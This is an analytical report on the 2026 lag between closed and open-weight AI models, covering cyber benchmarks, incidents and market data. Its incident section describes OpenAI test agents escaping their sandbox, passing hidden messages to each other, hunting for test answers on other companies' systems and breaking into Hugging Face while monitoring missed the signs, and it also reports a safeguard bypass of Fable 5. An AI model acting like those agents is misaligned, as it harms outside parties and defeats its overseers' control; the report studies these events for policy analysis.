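The capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of performance and an open-weight model matching it. Defenders have that long to find and fix weaknesses with the best closed models before anyone can download an equally capable one. The lag also matters to advocates of negotiated limits because a limit that binds only the leading closed developers stops working once others catch up. Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, counts on about six months of warning, but Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argues that open models are improving too quickly for restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos to matter for long.

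Most 2026 estimates of the lag fall between three and eight months. They differ mainly in what the testers measured and what they counted as catching up.

### Epoch AI's index

The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025, it estimated that open-weight models had lagged by an average of three months, or about 7 index points, since January 2023. For 1 January to 28 May 2026, it estimated a lag of four months, or 8 points.

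For each day in that period, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date on which the best model of the time was not significantly better. Index scores are uncertain, so Epoch recalculated them many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. It counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older model in at least 5% of the resamples. This rule is generous, and the lag grew to six months when Epoch instead required the open model's best-estimate score to be higher than the older model's.

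Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, was released on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6. That is above the 150.0 of GPT-5, released in August 2025, but below the 153.5 of Gemini 3 Pro, released that November. On the best estimates, Kimi K2.6 had not caught up with Gemini 3 Pro, which was five months older. The generous rule could still count the two as level because their margins of error overlap heavily.

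Epoch compares the 8-point gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those models eight and a half months apart, which is another reason to treat four months as a low estimate.

### One model, five lags

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested models on 70 short cybersecurity tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model from five months earlier. The institute also tested the models on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far in this attack as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

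The institute therefore puts the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten for open models released between January and September 2025. It gives the network results less weight because they come from fewer tests. It also warns against using these figures to infer the lag in other capabilities or to predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. The lag measures only how long ago closed models reached the level that open models have just matched, so matching today's best closed models could take more or less time.

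The American institute, CAISI, tested GLM-5.2 on software, science and mathematics as well as cybersecurity. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, used an index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. Together with the British tests, they give five lags for the same model:

| Test of GLM-5.2 | Closed model with a similar result | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 3.4 months |
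| Short cyber tasks (UK AISI) | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | 4 months |
| Combined cyber benchmarks (CAISI) | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| Combined benchmarks in all fields (CAISI) | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 6 months |
| Simulated network attack (UK AISI) | Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Just under 7 months |

Some tests are too easy to show a gap. On one set of school competition problems, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 98.6% and Mythos Preview at 99.5%. On PortBench, an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, Opus 4.8 60.7% and Mythos Preview 80.1%. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2, its model, between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on one of CAISI's own software tests, which could not have leaked into training data.

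DeepSeek said its V4 model was three to six months behind the frontier, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). CAISI's tests put V4 Pro eight months behind, at the level of GPT-5, and CAISI concluded that the gap between American and Chinese models was widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out that the Artificial Analysis index showed a steady gap instead, and that a government agency probably has a political agenda. CAISI's use of private questions is a plausible reason for its lower scores. CAISI estimated that GLM-5.2, released two months later, was six months behind, so the widening did not last.

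### Kimi K3 and its successors

Kimi K3's first results suggested a much shorter lag. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that the model beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the Arena's website coding contest and finished ahead of Opus 4.8 in the text ranking. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) found that Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmark results that Moonshot published, Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12.

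Moonshot chose those benchmarks, and Kimi K3's abilities are uneven. Mozilla, using mostly developers' own results, lists scores of 88.3 for Kimi K3 and 88.8 for Sol on a test of work in a computer terminal. But on professional knowledge work, Kimi K3 trails Fable 5 by 92 Elo points, which on the usual scale means graders would prefer Fable 5's work about 63% of the time.

The gap was much larger in the government tests reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In ExploitBench, a model must build attacks on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, while The Decoder reports an average of 76.2% for the leading American models. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, in which the attacker can run any code they want, whereas the best models reached it on an average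 of 20 of the 41 flaws. In the simulated network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so the institutes conclude only that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended systems by itself once it has access.

The two institutes did not convert these results into a lag in months. But in CAISI's earlier run of ExploitBench, GPT-5.5 scored 40.7%. The runs are not exactly comparable, since GLM-5.2's score differed by about 3 points between them, but Kimi K3 in July probably did not match what a closed model on public sale could do in April.

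This helps explain why experts disagreed so widely about Kimi K3. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who wrote that the model had overturned the conventional estimate of a six-to-eight-month gap. The article's headline puts the new gap at a couple of weeks. On the Artificial Analysis index, Kimi K3 trailed only Fable 5 and Sol. Fable 5 came out in June, so by that measure the closed frontier had passed Kimi K3's level only weeks before. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *On Kimi K3*, puts the overall lag at four months or more, with six as his median guess. He notes that Moonshot ran every benchmark at maximum effort, typically using far more tokens than Fable or Sol use on similar tests.

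Later estimates vary just as much. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared the newer GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models on an Epoch AI index built from about fifteen cyber benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open models were about seven months behind in a test of visual reasoning about photographs of half-built furniture. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) calculated on 3 December that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days.

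One technology executive told NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* that the lag had shrunk from ten months to four and "soon there won't be a gap at all". Later measurements don't support that prediction. Epoch's estimate of the general lag rose slightly between 2025 and 2026, and its October figure for cybersecurity is at the upper end of what UK AISI found in July.

### From months to task lengths

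A lag in months doesn't show how much less an open model can do. Mozilla estimates this from METR's time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the model completes half the time. If the closed frontier's horizon doubles at a steady rate, then:

ratio of task lengths = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

Mozilla's fit to METR's data puts open models about 4.4 months behind closed ones, whose time horizon (the length of task they can handle) doubles every 5.5 months. Closed models can therefore handle tasks about 1.7 times as long (2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 1.74). Opus 4.6 has a horizon of roughly 12 hours, so an open model 4.4 months behind it would have one of about 7 hours. Mozilla calls its calculation a simplified reproduction, so these figures are approximate.

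The same lag matters more when progress is faster. If horizons doubled every four months, a lag of 4.4 months would mean that the leading model's horizon was 2.14 times as long as the lagging model's. Mowshowitz says that Kimi K3 is fewer months behind than its predecessors were, but that each month now brings more progress.

Lyptus Research applied the idea to hacking, using 291 tasks. The Decoder reports that Lyptus found open-weight models lagging by 5.7 months and the horizon doubling every 5.7 months since 2024, which makes the frontier horizon twice the open-weight one. But the horizon depends on how much computing the tester allows. GPT-5.3 Codex had a horizon of 3.1 hours with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. That increase is 1.76 doublings, or about ten months of progress at the measured rate. If open models benefit similarly from larger budgets, an attacker could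 make up for the lag by spending more on computing.

Mozilla also gives open models a doubling time of 3.9 months, shorter than that of closed models. If both rates continued, the gap of 0.8 doublings would shrink by about 0.075 doublings a month and disappear in about 11 months. Epoch found no such narrowing in its broader index, which is a reason to distrust the separate rates.

### What the estimates leave out

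Epoch AI gives two reasons why its estimate of the lag may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to public ones. Leading closed developers also don't always release their best models. If a company finishes a model three months before selling it, an open model four months behind the company's products is seven months behind its best model. Those extra three months help only the defenders who get early access from the company.

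Other choices make open models look weaker than they are. UK AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. At advertised prices, one attempt at the simulated network attack cost about $85 with the closed model Opus 4.6, compared with $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek got much less far. An attacker who can afford one attempt with a closed model can therefore make several with an open one.

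The lag also does not measure how long defenders need. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were already public but had not yet reached users. A model several months behind the frontier was good enough for this, and a better closed model would have helped Firefox's users only if it got the fixes to them sooner.

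### How much distillation explains

Distillation, or training a model on a rival model's answers, should shorten the lag. Anthropic claims that it brings Chinese developers to within a few months of the frontier, but offers no measurement to support this. Training the same model with and without the rival's answers would measure the effect, but no such comparison for a leading open-weight model appears to be public.

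The indirect evidence of distillation is mixed. thezvi calls Kimi K3 "somewhat distilled" and judges it closer to the frontier in post-training, the later stage that shapes how a model answers and reasons, than in pre-training on large amounts of text. Distillation would probably produce this pattern, since a rival's answers are most useful in post-training. But a company with excellent engineers and too few chips would probably produce a model with the same pattern.

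The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is so much weaker at building cyberattacks. This could happen if the closed models refused to write attacks, because a model trained on their outputs would have no examples to learn from. However, CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier in cybersecurity than overall, which doesn't fit this pattern.

Other evidence suggests that Moonshot did much of the work itself. Kimi K3 is almost twice the size of DeepSeek V4, according to scaling01, and training a model that large takes a great deal of computing power whatever the developer adds afterwards. Fable 5 had been available for only a few weeks when Kimi K3 came out, so Moonshot had little time to learn from it, though it could have used older Claude models. Dean Ball of OpenAI called Kimi K3 a genuinely capable model, according to NDTV. None of this rules out distillation, since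 a company can do expensive training of its own and still copy a rival's answers.

### A pause that binds only the leaders

Suppose the leading closed developers agreed to stop improving their models, leaving aside the legal obstacles, and the open-weight developers did not. If both groups had been progressing at the same speed and the followers were four months behind, the followers would catch up in four months. More generally, the time is the original lag divided by the difference between the followers' speed and the leaders', with the old speed counted as 1:

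| Leaders | Followers | Time until the followers catch up |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Keep their speed | 4 months |
| Stop | Slow to half speed | 8 months |
| Slow to half speed | Keep their speed | 8 months |
| Slow to half speed | Slow to half speed | They don't |

Amodei's pacing proposal is closer to the third or fourth row, since he does not ask anyone to halt. Which of the two it would resemble depends partly on distillation. If followers depend on distilling the leaders' new models, slowing the leaders also slows the followers, and the limit lasts longer than the lag suggests.

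A complete stop would not have this effect immediately. The leaders would presumably keep selling their existing models, and followers could keep training on those models' answers. They would slow down only as they approached the leaders' level and ran out of better answers to copy. If Anthropic is right that distillation can't take a developer past its rivals, followers that relied on it would stall there. Followers with strong research of their own would overtake the paused companies, and the most capable models would then belong to developers the agreement did not bind.

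An agreement could prevent this without including everyone who downloads a model. Alexander points out in Astral Codex Ten that people with open weights can use a model but can't improve it the way a frontier laboratory can. The agreement would need to include the much smaller number of companies that train models near the frontier, and several of the most important are Chinese.

A four-month delay would help more against some dangers than others. It might be long enough to repair the most exposed software, if the repairs reached users promptly. It would help much less against a new pathogen if Amodei is right that defence takes years.

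## Incidents and access cut-offs in 2026

Two events dominated the argument in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's agents attacked the model-sharing company Hugging Face, and a government order took Anthropic's Fable 5 offline. Each is a single case, so it can show that such events are possible but not how often they happen.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which AI agents try to turn software flaws into working attacks. To measure the agents' full ability, OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse and left out the filters it applies to customers. The agents were supposed to have no internet access and, in most cases, no contact with one another.

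They got around both restrictions, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They left each other messages in a shared software store, reached the internet, and searched other companies' systems for the test's answers. At Hugging Face, they broke into the production systems and obtained a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no tampering with its public models or datasets.

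OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198. Most of the agents already had the required answer. But some had read the published description of the test and warned in their messages that the scorer would also check how they had found the answer, so they carried on. OpenAI's scorer didn't check this, and the attack didn't improve their scores. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* finds that only the attacker's speed and autonomy were new, not the methods.

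OpenAI took a long time to understand what was happening:

- **12 May:** During training, an agent leaves the first message for other agents.
- **Late May:** A team at OpenAI notices the messages and some forbidden internet access.
- **5 July:** Security staff respond to an outage that the agents caused, but the leaders in charge don't know about the message board.
- **11–13 July:** Agents break into Hugging Face.
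- **16 July:** Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who is responsible.
- **19–20 July:** An alert leads OpenAI to the agents and then to their connection with Hugging Face.
- **21 July:** OpenAI discloses its part.

In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) reports that sources told Reuters the company noticed only after someone had notified the FBI. Both accounts can be true, because OpenAI's own alert started its investigation, but Hugging Face had already gone to law enforcement and the public by then.

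Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, confirm that OpenAI's agents coordinated the attack. OpenAI had asked these outside investigators to examine only events from 7 to 13 July, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes. The account of the missed warnings in May and June therefore comes mainly from OpenAI. It is more credible than a denial would have been because it embarrasses the company.

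### What the open-weight model did

Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) reported that Hugging Face used a Chinese model to detect the attack and understand its scope, but the company's own account supports only the second claim. A monitoring system raised the alarm with the help of language models that the company doesn't name. Staff then closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. To help them work out what had happened, agents running on Z.ai's GLM-5.2 went through more than 17,000 recorded events, reconstructed the timeline, found which credentials the attackers had touched and separated real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of days.

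Hugging Face had first tried leading closed models, but the providers' filters blocked its requests. The requests contained real attack commands, and the filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. OpenAI confirmed in its statement that Hugging Face was already using open models for this work when the two companies made contact. Because Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines, it also didn't have to send the attackers' data, or the credentials in it, to another company.

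This is good evidence that the safeguards on closed models can obstruct a victim, and that using a local model can avoid this problem. It is weaker evidence that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. GLM-5.2 was months behind the models it was used to investigate but was still adequate for the task, perhaps because reading the record of an attack is easier than carrying one out. Its success in the investigation doesn't show whether it could have prevented the break-in.

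OpenAI later added Hugging Face to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which gives approved defenders access to its models' cyber capabilities. If Hugging Face had joined earlier, it might not have needed the open-weight model GLM-5.2. But such a programme helps only defenders who apply before an attack and are willing to send their data to the provider. Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable local model ready, but says it isn't arguing against safeguards on hosted models.

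Running a model locally also has risks. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) accepts that Chinese models could contain backdoors, flaws that someone plants in advance to exploit later. Local use keeps data in-house, but it wouldn't reveal whether the model had been trained to overlook certain attacks.

### How each camp reads the attack

The case is a nearly ideal example for advocates of open weights. Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* notes that the attack did not involve open weights and treats it as evidence against the "walled garden" approach. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says in OpenAI's statement that no single company working in secret will solve AI safety, and calls for every defender to have broad access. ORF America's *Why OpenAI's Hugging Face Hack is Part of a Wider Problem* argues that defenders should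 build on open models because the best closed ones are unreleased or require advance approval.

Critics of open weights can point out that the models in the test attacked with weakened refusals and without filters, conditions that anyone who downloads an open-weight model can create. OpenAI expects other models, including open ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* found that they had not yet done so, and that it was hard to estimate when they would. Epoch's author expects that the most capable models have so far done more good than harm, probably because their developers restrict access to them.

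OpenAI was also able to deactivate the research model that led the attack, encrypt its weights and restrict access to them, which no developer can do once the weights are public. But a closed developer's control depends on its monitoring, and OpenAI's monitoring failed for weeks. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs and failed to act on others. The attack therefore weakens the assumption that closed models are safe because their developers monitor them, but the ability to switch a model off is still an advantage.

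No person ordered the break-in, so the case is weak evidence of how criminals would use the same models. On ChinaTalk, the open-model researcher Nathan Lambert says he wasn't surprised that a model told to hack did so once its guard layers were off and a thousand copies were running. Anyone who downloaded the weights would have to pay to run that many copies. According to OpenAI, the agents behind most of the activity used an extraordinary amount of reasoning, so computing costs might limit who could repeat the attack even with the weights.

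Both sides were still using the case in November. Anthropic executive Guillaume Princen had said that open-weight models carry "more risk by definition", according to Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* Philip Rathle of the software company Neo4j cited Hugging Face's use of open models in its defence. One incident can't settle the disagreement, because open models could help one victim and still increase the total number of attacks.

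### The order against Fable 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and gave a few trusted partners Mythos 5, a version of the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Three days later, the US Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign person could use either model. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the order, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The order also covered foreigners in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

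On 26 June, the department let some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

The government published neither the order nor its reasons, as Just Security notes, so much of what is known comes from Anthropic. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official responsible for export controls, told a House committee that the government based the decision on its own evaluation of the risk. He said other departments had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require such a review.

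Anthropic says its tests undermine the case for the order because several less capable models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same exploit code. Four members of the House had already asked the Commerce Department whether open-weight models with similar capabilities remained in unrestricted use, in a letter that Rep. Liccardo's office published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). If Anthropic is right, the government withdrew a closed model over a capability people already had with downloaded models.

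Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, and the government has not published an evaluation to compare it with. The tests also covered only the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, so they don't show what a more powerful bypass might have allowed.

To resolve the dispute, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flags harmless coding requests more often. Hugging Face had the same kind of trouble two weeks later but doesn't name the providers. Stricter filters can reassure a government while making a closed model less useful to defenders.

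The order may also have affected other companies, because a developer that had just seen Fable 5 go offline might find a government request hard to refuse. OpenAI's restricted preview of GPT-5.6 came at the government's request, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Kessler later told Congress that developers now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary process for sharing models before release.

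### Dependence on one supplier and one government

In Europe, the suspension seemed to confirm an old fear that digital services could be turned off from abroad. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) describes it as the arrival of this "kill switch" and warns that data centres on French soil wouldn't remove the risk for American services. In India, the Hindustan Times editorial *Don’t close the doors on open-weight AI* argues that open weights remove the kind of dependence that lets one government switch off another country's capability overnight.

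AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* predicted modest short-term economic costs from the loss of access because users could turn to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or to open models that were only months behind. heise's *Europe can and must break free from AI dependencies* likewise argues that cybersecurity organisations lost little in their daily work, but it warns companies against relying on a single provider.

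Fable 5 had also been on sale for only three days, so few customers could have built anything important around it. Cutting off a model that hospitals had used for a year would be a much harder test.

Switching from Anthropic to OpenAI protects a European customer against trouble at one company but not against the US government, which can issue the same kind of order to both. An open-weight model protects against both risks, but only for the copy the customer already has. To get a better model, the customer still needs a developer, often a Chinese one, to keep publishing.

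Advocates of limits draw a different lesson from the episode, which is that the government stopped the use of a closed model within hours and could not have done so three days after the release of an open-weight one. That power is useful only if governments use it well. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) supports letting the government block unsafe releases but says that this order lacked a transparent and fair process grounded in technical facts.

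### Misuse that somebody recorded

The best-known case of deliberate misuse involves a closed model. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude for espionage against about thirty organisations and had succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic could investigate because the attackers were using its service. It keeps customer data for Fable 5 for 30 days, partly to study attempts to get around the safeguards. Developers know from such data that people are trying to use closed models for cyber and biological attacks, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open weight risk stance*.

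Misuse of a downloaded model leaves no such record with the developer. It becomes known in other ways, if at all. Victims came forward about the sexual images that Kapoor and colleagues discussed, but the victim of a cyberattack may see only the damage. Hugging Face had thousands of recorded events and couldn't tell whether the attacker was using a jailbroken closed model or an unrestricted open-weight one until it learned the answer from OpenAI. If a criminal had run an open-weight model on private machines, Hugging Face might never have identified the model, and the attack would not appear in any count of open-weight misuse.

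The effect on such a count can be large:

known cases = actual cases × share that someone traces to a model and makes public

Suppose criminals misuse closed and open-weight models 100 times each. If 30% of the closed-model cases become public but only 3% of the open-weight ones do, the public record will contain 30 closed-model cases and 3 open-weight ones, although the true numbers are equal. Nobody knows the real percentages, so nobody can calculate the true numbers from the public cases. A fair comparison would also need to adjust for how much people use each kind of model.

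The bias probably makes open-weight models look safer than they are, but it doesn't prove that much misuse is hidden. The short list of known cases could mean that misuse is rare, or that it is common but hard to trace. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* warns that the dangers may become clear only after a major incident.

The record for closed models also has gaps, because developers decide what to publish and their monitoring can miss misuse that resembles ordinary work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens of cases of agents misbehaving across the major AI companies and wants developers to log them systematically. Such logs would improve the record of what happens inside companies, but not of what people do with downloaded models. A fairer comparison of open and closed models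 would start from the attacks, with police and security firms recording which model an attacker used whenever seized equipment or malicious code reveals it.

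## Market data on concentration, price and use

Opponents of negotiated limits warn that they would entrench an oligopoly, a market in which a few sellers are each large enough to affect prices. Whether frontier AI already is one depends on which market they mean. An AI product draws on at least five kinds of business, and published weights affect some of them much more than others:

| Layer | What companies sell | What published weights change |
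|---|---|---|
| Chips | Processors for training and running models | Little, since a downloaded model still needs chips |
| Cloud | Computing power by the hour | Customers can move the same model from one cloud to another |
| Model training | New models | Rivals can build on a released model, but somebody must pay for the next one |
| Hosting | Access to a model, usually priced by the token | Many companies can sell the same model |
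| Applications | Products such as coding tools | Makers can modify a model and keep their copy |

Truthout's objection that a few companies lead in chips and cloud computing therefore holds no matter how many models developers publish. In model training, a small group leads, but others are close behind. Mozilla reports that on 1 September the four highest-ranked models on the Artificial Analysis index were closed and the next four were open. The index ranks ability rather than market share, however, and the figures for what customers use and pay are much harder to interpret.

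### Shares of use on OpenRouter

Most of the public figures come from one American company, OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to whichever model they choose and counts the tokens. The congressional report of 20 November also relies on OpenRouter's data. In August, 60% of token requests from the United States went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese, according to Uren's (2026) summary of the report in *America Needs Homegrown Open-Weight Models*.

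Chinese models' share of use by US companies grew very quickly, according to a CNBC investigation cited by Park in Forkast. It was 4.5% in the first half of 2025, at least 30% in every week from 8 February 2026, and 46% in the highest week by the middle of the year. But only two weeks after CNBC published, eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) reported a Bloomberg figure of roughly 60% for what seems to be the same measure. CNBC and Bloomberg probably defined "US companies" differently.

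Mozilla's much-quoted claim that open models account for about a third of "real-world AI usage" is also based on OpenRouter data. Business Standard (2026) explains that the figure is a share of the tokens on OpenRouter. Later counts are higher. Tunguz (2026), in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, an investor's blog post, puts open-weight models at 69.1% of the tokens that OpenRouter attributes to a named model in one week. By Mozilla's September edition, eight of the ten most used models were open, and seven of those eight were Chinese.

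Token counts exaggerate the lead because they measure how much text models read and write. A request for a recipe might use a few hundred tokens, while an agent repairing software for an hour might use millions. Dataconomy reports that programming grew from 11% to more than half of OpenRouter's tokens during 2025, and that free promotions inflated the count for MiniMax M2.5, a Chinese model. Counting requests instead gives each question and each step of an agent's work the same weight. Mozilla reports that a Google model led on that measure for 51 weeks, until a DeepSeek model overtook it on 3 August.

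### What router data miss

OpenRouter's data cover only the traffic that passes through it. They leave out companies that run downloaded weights on their own machines. This undercounts the use of open models, which is why the congressional report warns that router data could "drastically understate" the use of Chinese models. The data also undercount the use of closed models, because they leave out people who use ChatGPT and companies that buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or a cloud provider.

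The second probably involves more money. *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era* (Nagle, 2025) estimates that OpenRouter handles nearly 1% of global spending on language model APIs. Its customers are also unusual, because people who sign up for a router want to compare models and switch between them. Cheap models should therefore do better there than among companies with long contracts.

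An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose open models handle 60% of the tokens on routers but only 10% of the tokens that people use elsewhere, and that routers carry 2% of the total:

overall open share = 0.02 × 60% + 0.98 × 10% = 11%

Surveys can reach some developers missing from router data. Mozilla and the research firm SlashData found that 79% of developers use open models and 71% use closed ones, with half using both. But 51% had put an open model into a working product, compared with 63% for closed models. Larger companies were more likely to have closed models in production, but company size made little difference for open ones. Surveys count users rather than usage, so a developer who tried Qwen once counts as much as one who runs a business on it.

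### A third of the use and 4% of the revenue

Mozilla pairs its estimate of use with a second figure, that open models earn only 4% of the revenue. The two numbers may not belong together. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cites the same Mozilla report for 20% of tokens and 4% of revenue. Those are also the shares Nagle gives in his summary of a 2025 working paper with Daniel Yue of Georgia Tech, which found that closed models had about 80% of use and 96% of revenue and cost six times as much on average. These three figures fit one another exactly:

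open share of revenue = (20 × 1) ÷ (20 × 1 + 80 × 6) = 4%

If open models had a third of the use and cost a sixth as much as closed models, they would earn about 7.7% of the revenue. To earn only 4%, they would have to cost a twelfth as much. That is possible, but Mozilla more likely updated the share of use and kept an older share of revenue.

Even if the 4% figure is correct, it does not measure what the developers of open models earn. When an American host runs a DeepSeek model, the customer pays the host, and under a permissive licence DeepSeek may receive nothing. The figure also excludes the value of models that companies run for themselves, because no sale takes place.

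The leading closed developers earn far more revenue than a router can measure. Reuters reported in August, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Axios reported in September, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's was nearly $70 billion. Annualised figures scale up revenue from a recent period, often a month, to a full year. No auditor has checked these two figures, and the companies may count sales through cloud partners differently.

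Sacra's investor profile, *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, reports that OpenRouter charges a flat fee of about 5%. If nearly all of its $140 million in annual revenue comes from that fee, its customers spend about $2.8 billion a year on models, or roughly 2% of the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. The volume of Chinese models on OpenRouter grew sevenfold from March to August, while the company's revenue per token fell by about 60% because customers were choosing cheaper models.

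These revenues so far provide little support for Ball's prediction that open weights would discourage investment at the frontier, since both companies reached them while strong open models were available. But nobody knows how much more they would have earned without that competition.

### How much cheaper open models are

According to Uren, the congressional report finds that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. "Up to" matters here, because the answer depends on which two models one compares. Fortune (2026) gives an even larger gap for one pair: OpenAI's GPT-5.5 costs $5.00 per million input tokens and DeepSeek V4 Flash costs $0.14. But V4 Flash is DeepSeek's budget model. Comparisons between models of similar ability give smaller ratios:

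| Closed model | Open model | Price ratio | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed leader on the Artificial Analysis index | Best open model, three points lower | 1.7 | Mozilla |
| Fable 5 | Open model two points lower | 3.3 | Mozilla |
| Leading American models | Chinese open models | 2.5 to 10 | OpenRouter's analysts, in Fortune |
| Average closed model | Competing open models | 6 | Nagle |
| GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4-Pro, with comparable benchmark scores | About 12 | Fortune |
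| GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Flash, input tokens only | About 36 | Fortune |

The cost of a task to the customer is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens used. An open model that costs a sixth as much per token as a closed model but needs three times as many tokens therefore costs half as much per task.

Prices have also fallen for everyone. According to Mozilla figures reported by Business Standard, GPT-4-level performance cost about $20 per million tokens three years ago and now costs about $0.40. Mozilla attributes much of this drop to open releases, because Meta's Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek's models cut prices sharply within a few months in 2024 and other companies had to respond. The timing supports this explanation, but chips and software improved over the same years, and there is no similar market without open models for comparison.

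### Why customers still pay more

Nagle and Yue found that developers often chose a closed model even when an open one was both cheaper and better. They estimated that if everyone chose models on price and measured performance alone, the savings would be $24.8 billion a year, with a range of $20 billion to $48 billion. Nagle describes the central figure as about 70% of all spending on running language models, which would put total spending at about $35 billion. The $48 billion estimate exceeds that total, so it presumably assumes a larger market.

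His explanations are that customers have built their work around one model's behavior, trust a familiar brand, don't keep up with new releases, or want contractual assurances that open models don't come with. Some also worry about using Chinese models. Several of these are good reasons to pay more. For example, a hospital may want someone to be liable for failures, which benchmarks don't measure.

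The estimate also treats benchmark scores as accurate measures of model quality, but Epoch AI has found that open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones. If customers notice the difference in their own work, part of what Nagle and Yue count as waste is a sensible choice. Nagle is the advising chief economist at the Linux Foundation, which signed the July letter, but he describes the method in enough detail for others to challenge it.

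In Mozilla's survey, developers named computing and infrastructure most often as an obstacle to using open models (27%), followed by security and compliance (26%) and maintenance (24%). Only 17% said the models weren't good enough. Even when the weights are free, running a model well can be expensive, especially for a company whose own servers would sit idle at night.

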